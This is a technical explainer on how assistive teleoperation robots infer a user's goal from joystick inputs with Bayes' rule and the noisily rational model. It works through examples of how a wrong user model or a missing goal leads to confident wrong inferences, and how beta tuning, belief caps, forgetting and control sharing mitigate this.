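# Goal inference in assistive teleoperation when the robot's model of its user is wrong

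## How a robot infers an operator's goal from control inputs

In assistive teleoperation, a user steers a robot and the robot adds motion of its own to help. The user pushes a joystick or moves some other device but does not announce a destination, so the robot has to infer the destination from the steering. To do that, the robot needs an assumption about how people steer when they have a goal. Engineers use "shared autonomy" or "shared control" for the general arrangement in which a robot's motion combines the user's input with the robot's own assistance. The survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, uses the two terms interchangeably.

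In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) trace the idea to Goertz's 1963 manipulators for handling radioactive material, which could turn a crank even when the user's inputs were imprecise. In the early 1970s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the first systems to be called shared control, which were designed for work in space and inferred the desired task from the user's inputs. In more recent work, assistive robotics is the largest application, accounting for 49 of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed from three robotics venues between 2020 and 2024.

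The typical user in that work has a motor impairment and steers a robot arm to pick things up, open a cabinet or eat. Steering an arm directly is hard because placing a hand in space takes three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, plus a command for the gripper, while a joystick supplies only two or three numbers at a time. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes how many systems therefore make the user step through modes, such as one that moves the base of the arm and another that rotates the wrist. Input devices are also noisy. According to Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, limited input and noise together make direct control tedious and many goals unreachable. However, a robot that helps too much erodes the user's sense of control.

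### Bayes' rule over a goal set

A robot that infers goals usually starts from a list of candidates, its goal set: the cup, the box of tissues, the oven door. It attaches a probability to each one. These probabilities, which always sum to one, are its belief. Before the user touches the joystick the belief equals the prior, often the same number for every goal. Each input then changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

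b′(g) = P(u | x, g) · b(g) / Σ P(u | x, g′) · b(g′)

The goal g is one of the goals in the set, u is the user's latest input, and x is the robot's current state, such as the position of its hand. The probability of g is b(g) before the input and b′(g) after it. The likelihood, P(u | x, g), is how probable that input would be in that state if the user wanted g. The denominator sums over every goal g′ in the set so that the new probabilities add up to one. This update rule has changed little in a decade. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe their update as functionally identical to the one in earlier shared autonomy systems.

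The robot carries its belief over from one input to the next, so it uses the whole history of the user's steering. Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much this history improves prediction. They recorded eight people guiding a robot towards one of two objects on a table, always the farther one, and ran two predictors on the recordings. One used only the current input and picked the nearest object. The other measured how much of a detour the path so far would be for each object, and rated objects with larger detours as less likely. The second predictor identified the right object for significantly more of each trajectory. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that always making the farther object the target put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but they estimate that it would still have done worse without that disadvantage.

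Once the robot begins to help, its actions partly determine how the hand moves. A predictor that infers the goal only from where the hand has moved will therefore count the robot's own motion as evidence for the goal it was already heading for. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by multiplying the likelihoods of the user's inputs and leaving out the robot's actions.

### The noisily rational model

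Bayes' rule is bookkeeping. What the robot concludes from a push depends on the likelihood, and the likelihood comes from the user model, the robot's assumption about how likely each input is for each goal. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better inputs are exponentially more likely:

P(u | x, g) = exp(β · R(u, x, g)) / Z(x, g)

R(u, x, g) is a score for how good input u is in state x for someone who wants g. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an input by how much closer it brings the arm to the goal, minus a penalty for the effort of making it. Z(x, g) adds up the exponentials for every input the user could have made, so that the probabilities sum to one. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the model expects the user to choose high-scoring inputs. At β = 0, every input is equally likely whatever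 the goal, so the user's inputs carry no information about it. When β is large, the model puts nearly all the probability on the best input, and a single input can be nearly enough to determine which goal the robot infers.

Javdani and colleagues take the exponential form from maximum entropy inverse optimal control, a method for learning what a person is trying to minimise from examples of their behaviour. The model with the smallest worst-case prediction loss is one in which the probability of a sequence of actions falls exponentially with its cost. Their formula has no separate β, but doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. The exponential also gives every input a nonzero probability for any finite β, so a single slip of the hand can lower the probability of a goal but can never rule it out.

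### Two goals and five pushes

In a simple example, a robot hand can move in any direction on a flat surface, and the user's goal is either A, straight ahead (at 90 degrees), or B, to the right (at 0 degrees). The two goals start out equally probable, and both are so far away that their directions stay the same as the hand moves. The likelihood of a push given a goal is proportional to exp(β times the cosine of the angle between the push and the goal's direction), with β = 1. Fu and colleagues mention a likelihood of this kind, based on how well the user's input lines up with the motion that would serve each goal. The normaliser Z is the same for A and B, because the possible pushes form the same full circle around either direction, so it cancels.

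It is easiest to follow the odds of A against B, or their natural logarithm, the log-odds. Each push adds

β · (cos(angle to A) − cos(angle to B))

to the log-odds. A user who pushes straight at A makes an angle of 0 degrees with A and 90 degrees with B. The cosines are 1 and 0, and the push adds 1. After one push the odds are 2.7 to 1 and A has 73% of the probability. After three the odds are 20 to 1, or 95%. Five pushes bring the log-odds to 5, which is odds of 148 to 1, or 99.3% for A.

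A less careful push, 30 degrees to the right of A, adds only 0.37, and five such pushes give A a probability of 86%. A push at 45 degrees, midway between the goals, adds nothing. The choice of β matters as much as the steering. With β = 2, five pushes straight at A give odds of about 22,000 to 1, while with β = 0.2 the same five pushes give 2.7 to 1, the same odds that a single push gave before.

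### Acting on the belief

Policy blending is the simpler way of turning a belief into motion. The robot picks the most likely goal, computes the command it would give to reach that goal, and executes a weighted average of this command and the user's own:

executed command = α · (user's command) + (1 − α) · (robot's command)

The weight α is the user's share of control, from 0 (the robot drives alone) to 1 (the user has direct control). In the example, if the user pushes 30 degrees to the right of A and α is 0.5, the hand moves 15 degrees to the right of A. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that a range of existing techniques fit this formula, though it attaches α to the robot's command, so its values run the other way. It argued that the user's share should depend on the user and on how reliable the robot's prediction is. One of its measures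 of reliability is the hand's distance from the predicted goal, and the robot takes over more as the hand gets closer. Liu and colleagues use both distance and the robot's belief. They hold the user's share at a baseline until the probability of the leading goal passes a threshold, then lower it as that probability rises and the hand comes near.

Hindsight optimization chooses actions without first picking one goal. Javdani and colleagues treat assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden and the planner learns about it only through observations. Here the hidden part is the user's goal, and the observations are the user's inputs. An exact solution would weigh every future input and every future change of belief, which is generally infeasible. Their approximation supposes that the true goal will become known right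 after the next step. For each goal, the robot can then compute the total penalty still to come if it takes a given action now. It averages these penalties, weighted by its belief in each goal, and chooses the action with the lowest average. If the penalty in the example is simply the distance left to travel, the best action before the first push is to move at 45 degrees, which brings the hand closer to both goals. After one push at A, the best action is to move at about 70 degrees, and after five it is to move almost straight ahead. The full method also penalizes the robot for departing from the user's command, which would pull these directions towards the user's push. Because the approximation assumes that the uncertainty will vanish by itself, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a robot that kept probing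 its user would probably be frustrating.

The two methods differ most when the robot's belief is spread over several goals. Blending then has no good candidate to help with, so a sensible rule leaves the user to steer. Hindsight optimization can still help if some action serves several goals. Javdani and colleagues compared the two methods with ten people who used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization, participants were significantly faster and gave significantly less input. But their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), a lean towards blending that was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own". The participants all had experience in robotics, and ten such people provide only weak evidence about what users with motor impairments would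 want. The sample size is normal for the field, however. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten participants among the surveyed studies with more than two.

Some systems combine the two. In the pipeline that *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes as standard, the robot averages its commands for all the goals, weighted by its belief in each, and then blends the result with the user's command.

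### What the inference takes for granted

Whichever way the robot acts, its belief is only as good as three assumptions about the user, and each of them can fail.

In the noisily rational model, the user's errors are independent noise around good actions. The best input is always the most probable, and the worse an input is, the less probable it is. Multiplying the likelihoods also treats each input as independent of the earlier ones, given the state and the goal, so the fifth push toward A adds as much to the log-odds as the first.

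The prediction assumes that the user knows how the robot responds. The score R rates an input by its actual effect on the arm, which Javdani and colleagues, for instance, compute from a known, fixed mapping from joystick inputs to robot motions. A user who picks good inputs by that standard must have an internal dynamics model (a belief about what their inputs will make the robot do) that matches the real robot. The prediction also assumes that users steer as if there were no assistance.

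The method assumes that the true goal is in the goal set. Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed goals, leaving none for any other goal. In the example, the probabilities of A and B add up to 100% before the first push and after every push. Fu and colleagues point out that the things a person might want in a kitchen are potentially endless, whereas standard systems use a list that a designer fixed beforehand, such as the locations of all the nearby objects.

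## Why a wrong user model makes the robot confident in the wrong goal

Suppose the user in the running example wants neither A nor B. Their goal lies almost directly to the left, at 170 degrees, and is missing from the goal set. They push straight at it, so each push makes an angle of 80 degrees with A and 170 degrees with B. The cosines are 0.17 and −0.98, so with β = 1 each push adds 1.16 to the log-odds of A. After five pushes, the odds are 328 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 99.7%. That is higher than the 99.3% A reached after five pushes when the user wanted A and pushed straight at it.

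The robot's model is misspecified in this case, meaning that no setting of it matches the process that produced the user's inputs. More inputs can then make the robot's belief about the goal more certain while it stays wrong, whereas with a correct model they make the belief both more certain and more accurate.

### The goal with the closest predictions wins

Let P(u) be the probability that the user makes input u, and let Q_A(u) and Q_B(u) be the probabilities that the robot's model assigns to u if the goal is A or B. Each input adds ln Q_A(u) − ln Q_B(u) to the log-odds of A. Over many inputs, the total change is roughly the number of inputs times the average of that term under P.

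The average has a simple form in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts data that come from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(u) · ln(P(u) / Q(u))

The sum runs over all possible inputs, and becomes an integral if the range of directions is continuous. The divergence is zero if the model's predictions match the user's behaviour exactly, and large if the model gives a low probability to inputs that the user often makes. On average, each push adds D(P ‖ Q_B) − D(P ‖ Q_A) to the log-odds of A. If the model's predictions for A are closer to the user's actual behaviour than its predictions for B, the log-odds of A keep growing, whether or not the user wants A.

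Suppose instead that the user's pushes scatter around 170 degrees exactly as the noisily rational model with β = 1 would expect for a goal in that direction, so that the model's only error is the missing goal. The divergence of the user's behaviour from the model's predictions is then 0.37 for goal A and 0.89 for goal B, and the average push adds the difference, 0.52, to the log-odds of A. For an equally noisy user who does want A, the divergences are 0 and 0.45, so the average push adds only 0.45, which means that evidence for A builds up more slowly than it does from the user who does not want A.

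With a smaller β, the robot becomes just as confident in A but needs more pushes. With β = 0.2, five pushes straight at 170 degrees give A a probability of 76%, and 25 pushes give it the same 99.7% as before.

Statisticians established the general result long before anyone applied it to robots. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian belief ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier, even if none of them is true. This set contains only the true hypothesis when the model is correct, but may contain several when it is incorrect, and the belief may then never settle into fixed probabilities for them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with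 the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution, and worked out how fast this happens.

The belief can also fail to settle in the running example. This happens when a noisy user heads for a goal at 225 degrees, directly away from the midpoint between A and B. The two goals predict this user's pushes equally badly, so the average push adds nothing to the log-odds. Individual pushes still raise or lower the log-odds at random, and the log-odds tend to drift further from zero as the pushes accumulate. After 100 pushes, the robot will be more than 95% sure of A or of B about three times in four. If the user keeps steering, the robot's belief will eventually switch to the other goal, and then back again.

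The direction of the divergence matters because the average is taken over what the user does, not what the model expects. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure a user model's error in the same direction in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, because the data come from the real person. They point out that a model can score well only if it covers the actions the person takes.

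### Belief compares the listed goals only with one another

The robot in the missing-goal example had evidence that something was wrong. Under its model, a user who wants A is 0.94 times as likely to push at 170 degrees as a user who steers at random (β = 0). Over five such pushes, this ratio falls to 0.73, so goal A explains the steering slightly worse than random steering does. Goal B explains it much worse, with a ratio of 0.002. If the user had pushed straight at A five times, the ratio for A would have been 46.

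Bayes' rule divides by the total for all the listed goals, a step called normalization. This keeps the ratio between A and B but removes from the belief any information about how well either goal explains the pushes. Values of 0.73 for A and 0.002 for B give A a probability of 99.7%, and so would values of 730 and 2.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* against using the robot's belief about the goal to set how much it helps. When the user wants a goal the robot doesn't know, every known goal explains the inputs badly, but after normalization the leading goal can still have a high probability, unless the inputs happen to look equally unlikely for all of them. In one of their simulations, the probability of one wrong goal quickly went to 1.

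A high probability for the leading goal is therefore poor evidence that the robot has understood the user. It means only that the other listed goals fit worse, which can easily happen when the list has just two goals.

### The right goal on the list, the wrong model of steering

The same thing can happen when the true goal is in the goal set. Suppose the user wants A but misjudges the stick's axes by 60 degrees, perhaps because the stick sits at an angle to the arm. They push in what they think is the straight-ahead direction, and the arm moves at 30 degrees. The robot scores the push by the arm's actual motion, which is 60 degrees away from A and 30 degrees away from B, so each push subtracts 0.37 from the log-odds of A. After five pushes B has 86% of the probability, and after ten it has 97.5%.

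Even if the user pushed in exactly the same direction every time, with no noise, to reach a goal the robot knows about, the robot would still converge on the other one. Hong and colleagues describe this as a typical failure in shared autonomy. Someone unfamiliar with the interface or with how the robot moves steers badly, and the robot infers the wrong goal.

Not every misjudgement makes the robot confident in the wrong goal. If the user were wrong by 40 degrees instead of 60, the arm would move at 50 degrees, slightly closer to A's direction than to B's, and each push would add 0.12 to the log-odds of A. The robot would slowly infer the right goal, even though its model of the user was still wrong. The inferred goal flips at an error of 45 degrees in this layout, but the threshold may differ in others. The 60-degree example also leaves out that most people would notice within ten pushes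 that the arm was going the wrong way.

A user's habits can also make the robot confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the user always swings the arm to the right first, to clear an obstacle or get a better view, and only then heads for A. Five pushes to the right subtract 5 from the log-odds of A, and the robot's probability for B rises to 99.3%.

The main error here is that the model treats the five pushes as independent when they all come from one habit, so it counts that habit five times. Once the robot has observed the first push, the other four add almost no information. If it counted all five as a single push, B would have a probability of 73%. Sampling the joystick more often makes the error worse unless the designer also scales down β, because the same swing then counts as ten or fifty pushes.

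More data can eventually correct the error from a habit of this kind, unlike the error from a missing goal. Once the user turns towards A, each straight push adds 1 to A's log-odds, so A gets back to even odds after five pushes and reaches a probability of 95% after eight. But the robot may start to help before then.

Real users do steer in ways like these. In the 2012 study by Dragan and Srinivasa, some participants moved one joint at a time to divide up the problem, and some took different paths because of obstacles. When the two researchers kept the recorded paths but moved the object the user was not reaching for, their detour-based predictor in some cases wrongly chose the rightmost object. They caution that a real user would have adapted the path to the new layout, but they attribute the underlying problem to an incorrect model of human behaviour. They also found a weakness caused by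 geometry alone. If two goals lie on one line from the starting point, they stay equally probable as long as the user keeps to the line, and a small deviation makes the predictor favour the farther one.

### What happens when the robot starts to pull

So far the robot has only observed the user. Once it acts on a wrong belief, the user sees the arm moving somewhere they did not ask for and responds. Counting only the user's inputs as evidence, as Javdani and colleagues do, stops the robot from treating its own motion as support for its guess, but that motion still influences the inputs. Dragan and Srinivasa listed this closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for shared control in 2013. The loop also violates the assumption in Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem that observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

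The loop can work in the user's favour. The robot now assigns a 99.3% probability that the user who habitually swings right wants B. It blends its own command with the user's in equal shares (α = 0.5), and both commands have the same strength, so when the user pushes straight ahead, the arm moves at 45 degrees. The natural reaction is to exaggerate by pushing further left. A push at 135 degrees adds 1.41 to the log-odds of A, more than a push straight at A would, so four such pushes are enough to make A the more likely goal again.

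Dragan and Srinivasa saw this happen when their robot headed aggressively for the wrong object. Participants quickly moved against it, which lowered the predictor's confidence, and the robot then followed the user. They concluded that users can easily spot and correct this kind of mistake. But their experiment was a favourable case, because the true target was always one of the two objects the robot knew about, and they had deliberately set up the wrong predictions so that the user could still correct them.

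The outcome is very different if the goal is missing, as with the earlier user who wants to go to 170 degrees while the robot is 99.7% sure of A. With equal shares, pushing straight at the goal moves the arm at 130 degrees. To make the arm go where they want, the user has to push at 250 degrees, mostly backwards, and even then the arm moves at only 17% of full speed. The robot interprets that push as if the user were steering without assistance, so it takes it as evidence that they want something in the direction of 250 degrees. Because that direction is closer to B's than to A's, each push subtracts 0.60 from the log-odds of A.

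After ten of these pushes B is slightly ahead, and a robot that helps with the most likely goal now pulls to the right, toward another wrong goal. If the robot instead gives back control when its belief is evenly divided, the user steers at 170 degrees again, and three pushes later the probability of A is back at 96%. The user's corrections only shift probability between the goals in the robot's set, which doesn't include the user's actual goal.

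Economists study a similar problem, in which someone with a misspecified model acts on their belief, observes the consequences and updates the belief. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that such a learner's actions sometimes never converge.

### When the user cannot or does not push back

The user's inputs must also still have enough effect to correct the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that under policy blending some input will always get a stuck robot moving, unless the robot opposes every input with exactly the force needed to cancel it, or has full control and has stopped moving. This does not guarantee that the user can reach their goal, because a robot with full control meets the theorem's conditions the whole time it is driving to the wrong one.

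Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, worked out how far the user can move the arm from a goal that the robot believes in. In their system, the robot's command towards a goal is proportional to the remaining distance. When the user and robot have equal shares of control, as the robot becomes certain of a goal, the arm ends up within a region around it whose radius equals the size of the user's largest possible command. This keeps imprecise inputs from pushing the arm far from the right goal, but it also prevents the user from moving the arm out of the region around a wrong goal for as long as the robot believes in it. The region shrinks as the user's share, α, decreases, and at α = 0.2 its radius is a quarter of what it is at α = 0.5.

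In that system, a wrong belief can also change what the joystick does. Jeon and colleagues built it for eating, where the user has to reach a piece of food and then cut or stab it, all with a two-axis joystick. While the robot is unsure of the goal, the joystick indicates which food the user wants. Once it is confident, the same movements control the cutting. If the robot has become confident in the wrong plate, a user who pushes towards the right one might therefore move the fork instead. To prevent this, Jeon and colleagues train the mapping with an added reward for ensuring that, for each goal, some joystick input still moves the arm towards it. In simulations in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), training of this kind let simulated users who changed their minds partway through a task reach the new goal. The reward covers only goals in the goal set, so it doesn't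 help users reach an unlisted one.

Users may also stop giving useful inputs. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people play a computer game in which they steered a fast-moving ball to pop bubbles under three levels of assistance. As the assistance increased, players changed the direction of their inputs less. When the robot had full control and used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted, ten players described pressing keys more or less at random, compared with one under direct control. This did not hurt the players because the assistance was working well, but a robot that has taken over on a wrong belief needs informative inputs to detect the error. Dragan and Srinivasa found a milder version of the same effect. Their predictor identified the goal significantly more often under timid assistance than under aggressive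 assistance, because people steered less precisely when the robot did more.

Some users may go along with the robot. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed a robot around this possibility in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. The robot models how people adapt to it and tries to guide them towards an effective strategy, sometimes against their preference. If a user yields to a robot that has the wrong goal, their inputs start to agree with its guess. In the running example, every push that follows the robot towards A adds another 1 to A's log-odds.

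### Averaging over goals does not help

Hindsight optimization and systems that average commands across goals avoid committing to a single goal. They weight each goal by the robot's belief in it, so averaging protects the user only while that belief is spread across several goals.

After five pushes towards the unlisted goal at 170 degrees, the belief assigns 99.7% to A and 0.3% to B. If the penalty is the distance left to travel, the best action on average is to move at 89.8 degrees, compared with 90 degrees if the robot committed to A. For the user who misjudges the stick, the best action on average after ten pushes is 1.5 degrees away from the direction of B, while the goal they want is at 90 degrees. Hindsight optimization's penalty for departing from the user's command moderates these directions, but it does not grow when all the goals explain the user's behavior badly.

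If the user's goal is missing from the robot's list, averaging over the listed goals fails even before the belief collapses onto one of them. The robot's initial 45-degree compromise moves the arm away from a goal at 170 degrees. Zurek and colleagues say that a robot that plans over its whole belief will interfere with a user whose goal is unlisted, although their experiments tested policy blending.

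Aronson and Short ran a test that comes closer. In a public space at a university, 30 people used a joystick to position a robot arm over one of two cups of candy, while the robot averaged its assistance over three goals. None of these goals was a cup; they formed a triangle around the cups. The robot scaled the averaged command up to full strength, so it pulled just as hard when it was unsure. With equal shares, people grasped a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts.

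The 16 people with fewer than two successes in four attempts then moved to a user's share of 0.8 and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The five best moved to a share of 0.2 and succeeded in 10 of 20. These figures do not isolate the effect of the user's share, because the robot also moved at half speed in the easier condition and faster in the harder one, different people took part in each, and everyone had already practised. The study also had no condition without assistance, so it is unclear how many of the early failures the robot caused.

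Several participants described looking for positions where the arm would stay roughly still over a cup, then starting the descent from there. At these positions, the robot's pull and their own input balanced. The successes did not come from correcting the robot's belief, since no cup was on its list. Aronson and Short caution that the task was simple, and that people may not find such positions in more complex tasks.

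## Keeping the noisily rational model and limiting what the robot can do

A wrong belief about the user's goal does little harm if the robot cannot act on it strongly or for long. Designers can therefore keep the noisily rational model, even though it is only roughly true, and limit how fast the belief changes, how extreme it becomes, or how much control the robot gains from it.

### The case for the simple model

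According to *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), Bayesian goal inference for shared autonomy typically assumes that users noisily optimize some cost. One advantage of this assumption is that it requires no data on the individual. Once a designer has chosen a way to score inputs and a value for β, the robot can start inferring goals from a new user's first input. Modeling one person's particular errors requires recordings of that person steering, which many of the intended users find hard.

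The model is also fast to compute. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) designed a simple cost function by hand. It stays constant far from a target and falls steadily once the robot is near it. They say it is by no means the best cost function, but its exact solution lets the robot update its belief and its motion 50 times a second.

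The user can also correct the robot's mistakes. Javdani and colleagues argue that a user who keeps steering provides evidence when the robot needs it, because when two goals require different motions, an input that suits one suits the other poorly. They also keep the user model out of planning by having the robot compute the best action for each goal as if the user will stop steering and it will finish alone. An error in the user model can then distort the robot's belief about the goal, but not its plan for any particular goal.

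The best argument for the model is that assistance built on it has helped people who do not fit it. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to position a fork over one of three bites of food, using a two-axis joystick and three control modes. Participants succeeded significantly more often with assistance from hindsight optimization than with direct control. Under the model, a user's inputs scatter around the best overall motion, but the inputs of people who move an arm two axes at a time do not.

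In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2018), Jain and Argall had 12 able-bodied novices use a robot arm to fetch objects, pour, and put a dish in a rack. With assistance, the novices finished significantly faster and switched modes significantly less often, but they always did the unassisted trials first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In both experiments, the user's goal was on the robot's list of possible goals, so the results suggest that the model can handle clumsy steering but don't show whether it can handle a goal missing from the list.

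### Lowering β

The easiest safeguard is to assume that the user is noisier than they probably are. The belief then moves more slowly. For the running example, this table gives the number of identical pushes it takes for the leading goal to reach 95%:

| β | User wants A and pushes straight at it | User wants the unlisted goal at 170°; robot infers A | User wants A but misjudges the stick by 60°; robot infers B |
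|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 13 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 51 | 161 |

Lowering β delays the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it. Which goal the evidence favors does not depend on β, so a robot that infers the wrong goal at one positive value will eventually infer it at any other. Lowering β also delays help for the user whom the robot models correctly. At β = 0.05, that user must push 59 times before the robot assigns A a 95% probability, and may have reached A unaided by then.

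A low β is more useful against temporary errors. When the user who habitually swings right before heading for A makes five pushes to the right, the robot's probability for B rises to 99.3% if β = 1, but only to 73% if β = 0.2. If the robot helps only once a goal reaches 80%, the lower β keeps it from pulling this user toward B. The user still needs five pushes toward A to make the two goals equally likely again.

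### Fitting β to data

A designer can avoid guessing β by choosing the value that best explains recorded steering. Jain and Argall fitted one value, 0.045, to data from a pilot experiment and used it for all 12 participants. They score inputs differently from the running example, so this value is not comparable with those in the table. They planned to fit a separate value for each user and pursued this in *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2019).

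Fitting β corrects a wrong estimate of how noisy the user is, but it can't correct an error that isn't noise. Suppose the robot asks the user who misjudges the stick by 60 degrees to steer to a known goal, and fits β to the result. The best fit is the β at which the model's average cosine between push and goal matches the observed one. Every push is off by 60 degrees, so the observed cosine is always 0.5 and the fitted β is 1.16. This is higher than the designer's original value of 1, so the robot now relies slightly more on this user's pushes. After ten pushes, it assigns the wrong goal a probability of 98.6% instead of 97.5%. Only a constant error of 90 degrees or more would bring the fitted β down to zero and stop the inference.

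Calibration does not help with a missing goal either. The designer can calibrate only on known goals, and a user who steers well toward those gets a high β. When that user wants something else, the high β makes the robot confident in a wrong goal sooner.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much fitting β helps a robot learn a reward function (a score for how desirable each outcome is) from a person's behaviour. They used small grid worlds, not teleoperation. The robot first observed the person pursuing known rewards and fitted β to that behaviour, then used the fitted value to infer an unknown reward. They compared this with a default of β = 1 and with an "oracle" that knew exactly how the simulated person behaved.

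When the simulated people were noisily rational, fitting β did about as well as the oracle, and much better than the default if the people were very noisy. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry mathematically. If a person always chooses optimally, the true reward explains their choices at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the robot assumes, but if the person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers without a good estimate to err on the low side. But they measured the quality of the learned reward after a fixed amount of feedback, which leaves out the main drawback of a low β in teleoperation, that help arrives late.

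They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved on the default for people who neglected later rewards and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moments, but not for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. This optimism is the bias closest to misjudging a joystick, because the person plans with a wrong idea of what their actions will lead to. The best β for a very optimistic person also varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted on one task may not suit the next. Even where fitting helped, the results often fell well short of the oracle's.

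In a study with seven people, the fitted value worked better than the default when participants demonstrated what they wanted through a deliberately slippery interface. A grid-world study this small is weak evidence about assistive arms, but the simulated results agree with the calculation for the misjudged stick. Ghosal and colleagues caution against making robots treat all human behaviour as noisily rational.

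In all of this work, the designer sets β before the task begins. A robot can also re-estimate β during the task and treat a low value as a sign that no listed goal fits.

### Capping the belief and forgetting old inputs

A belief limit stops any goal's probability from rising above a fixed value, such as the 0.95 that Fu and colleagues use. With two goals, a limit of 0.95 keeps the log-odds between −2.94 and 2.94. The user who wants the unlisted goal at 170 degrees raises A's probability to the limit on the third push, and it stays at 95% however many more pushes follow.

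The limit bounds how wrong the belief can become, and therefore how much contrary evidence is needed to reverse it. After five pushes to the right, the user who habitually swings right would need six straight pushes to make A the more likely goal without the limit, but needs only three with it. If faster sampling makes the same swing count as fifty pushes, the user needs more than fifty straight pushes without the limit, but still only three with it.

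The limit helps much less with the missing goal. Most designs that use a threshold will start assisting at a probability of 95%, even if the goal is wrong. Averaging over the goals hardly helps, because with A at 95% and B at 5%, the best action is to move at 87 degrees, almost straight at A. A designer could set the limit below the threshold for assistance, but then the robot would never assist.

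Forgetting gives old inputs less weight than recent ones. Jain and Argall do this by assuming that at every step there is a small probability, Δ, that the user has switched to another goal. Before each new input, with n goals in the set, the robot replaces its belief b(g) with

(1 − Δ) · b(g) + Δ · (1 − b(g)) / (n − 1)

This moves some probability from the leading goals to the others. The paper sets Δ to 0.1. In the running example with β = 1, two straight pushes are now enough for the user who habitually swings right to make A the most probable goal again. For the user who misjudges the stick, the probability of B levels off at 81%.

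With forgetting, a user who keeps pushing straight at A raises the probability of A to 94.0%, where it stays. The user who wants the unlisted goal raises it to 95.2%, so the robot still gives A a slightly higher probability when A is wrong. Lowering β to 0.2 as well reduces these ceilings to 71% and 74%. A robot that waits for 80% would then never help either user, including the one who wants A.

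There is some evidence that forgetting works on real steering. Jain and Argall asked their participants to change goals partway through some trials. After the switch, a predictor that used the whole path without forgetting often gave a high probability to the wrong goal. Their own method, which does forget, gave significantly more accurate probabilities. On trials without a switch, the predictor without forgetting was correct slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The two predictors also differed in other ways, so forgetting may not explain all of the difference in their results.

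They also had people watch recorded arm movements and name the goal. These observers tended to say they were unsure rather than guess wrong. The best algorithm was correct more often than the observers were.

### Leaving the user in charge

Limits on the robot's belief still leave it free to act on whatever it believes, so many systems also limit how much control it has. When the user and robot had equal shares of control, the user who wanted the goal at 170 degrees had to push almost directly against a robot that was sure the goal was A, and the arm moved at only 17% of full speed. With a user's share of 0.9, the same user only needs to push at 176 degrees, and the arm moves at 91% of full speed, even though the robot's belief is just as wrong.

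In general, a user with more than half of the control can move the arm in any direction, whatever the robot believes. Jain and Argall let the robot's share rise to 70% when the leading goal is more than 90 percentage points ahead of the next. At that setting, a user whose commands are no stronger than the robot's can turn the arm at most 25 degrees away from the robot's direction until the belief changes. Applied to the running example, with forgetting and β = 1, their rule would give maximum assistance to the user with the unlisted goal, while the user who wants A would fall just short of it. (Their full system also uses the distance to each goal, which this calculation leaves out.)

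A large user's share weakens the robot's help when the robot is correct. If a user wants A but pushes 30 degrees to the right of it, the robot corrects the direction by 15 degrees with equal shares, but by only 3 degrees when the user's share is 0.9.

Dragan and Srinivasa examined this trade-off in an early experiment, reported in 2012 and again in 2013. Eight people steered an arm to grasp one of two objects. The assistance was either timid or aggressive, the robot's prediction either right or wrong, and the task either easy or hard. Aggressive assistance was better on hard tasks when the prediction was right, and timid assistance was better when the prediction was wrong. The experiment indicates the direction of these effects, but eight participants are too few to estimate their size reliably.

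Later work supports the idea that task difficulty matters. In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, where direct control was fairly easy, participants felt significantly more in control with blending than with hindsight optimization, which helps from the start. In the harder feeding task, participants preferred hindsight optimization. Blending did not assist until it could identify one goal, which took 29.4 seconds on average, and it assisted for only 31% of the time. A robot that waits to identify the goal can therefore leave people without help for most of a task in which they want it.

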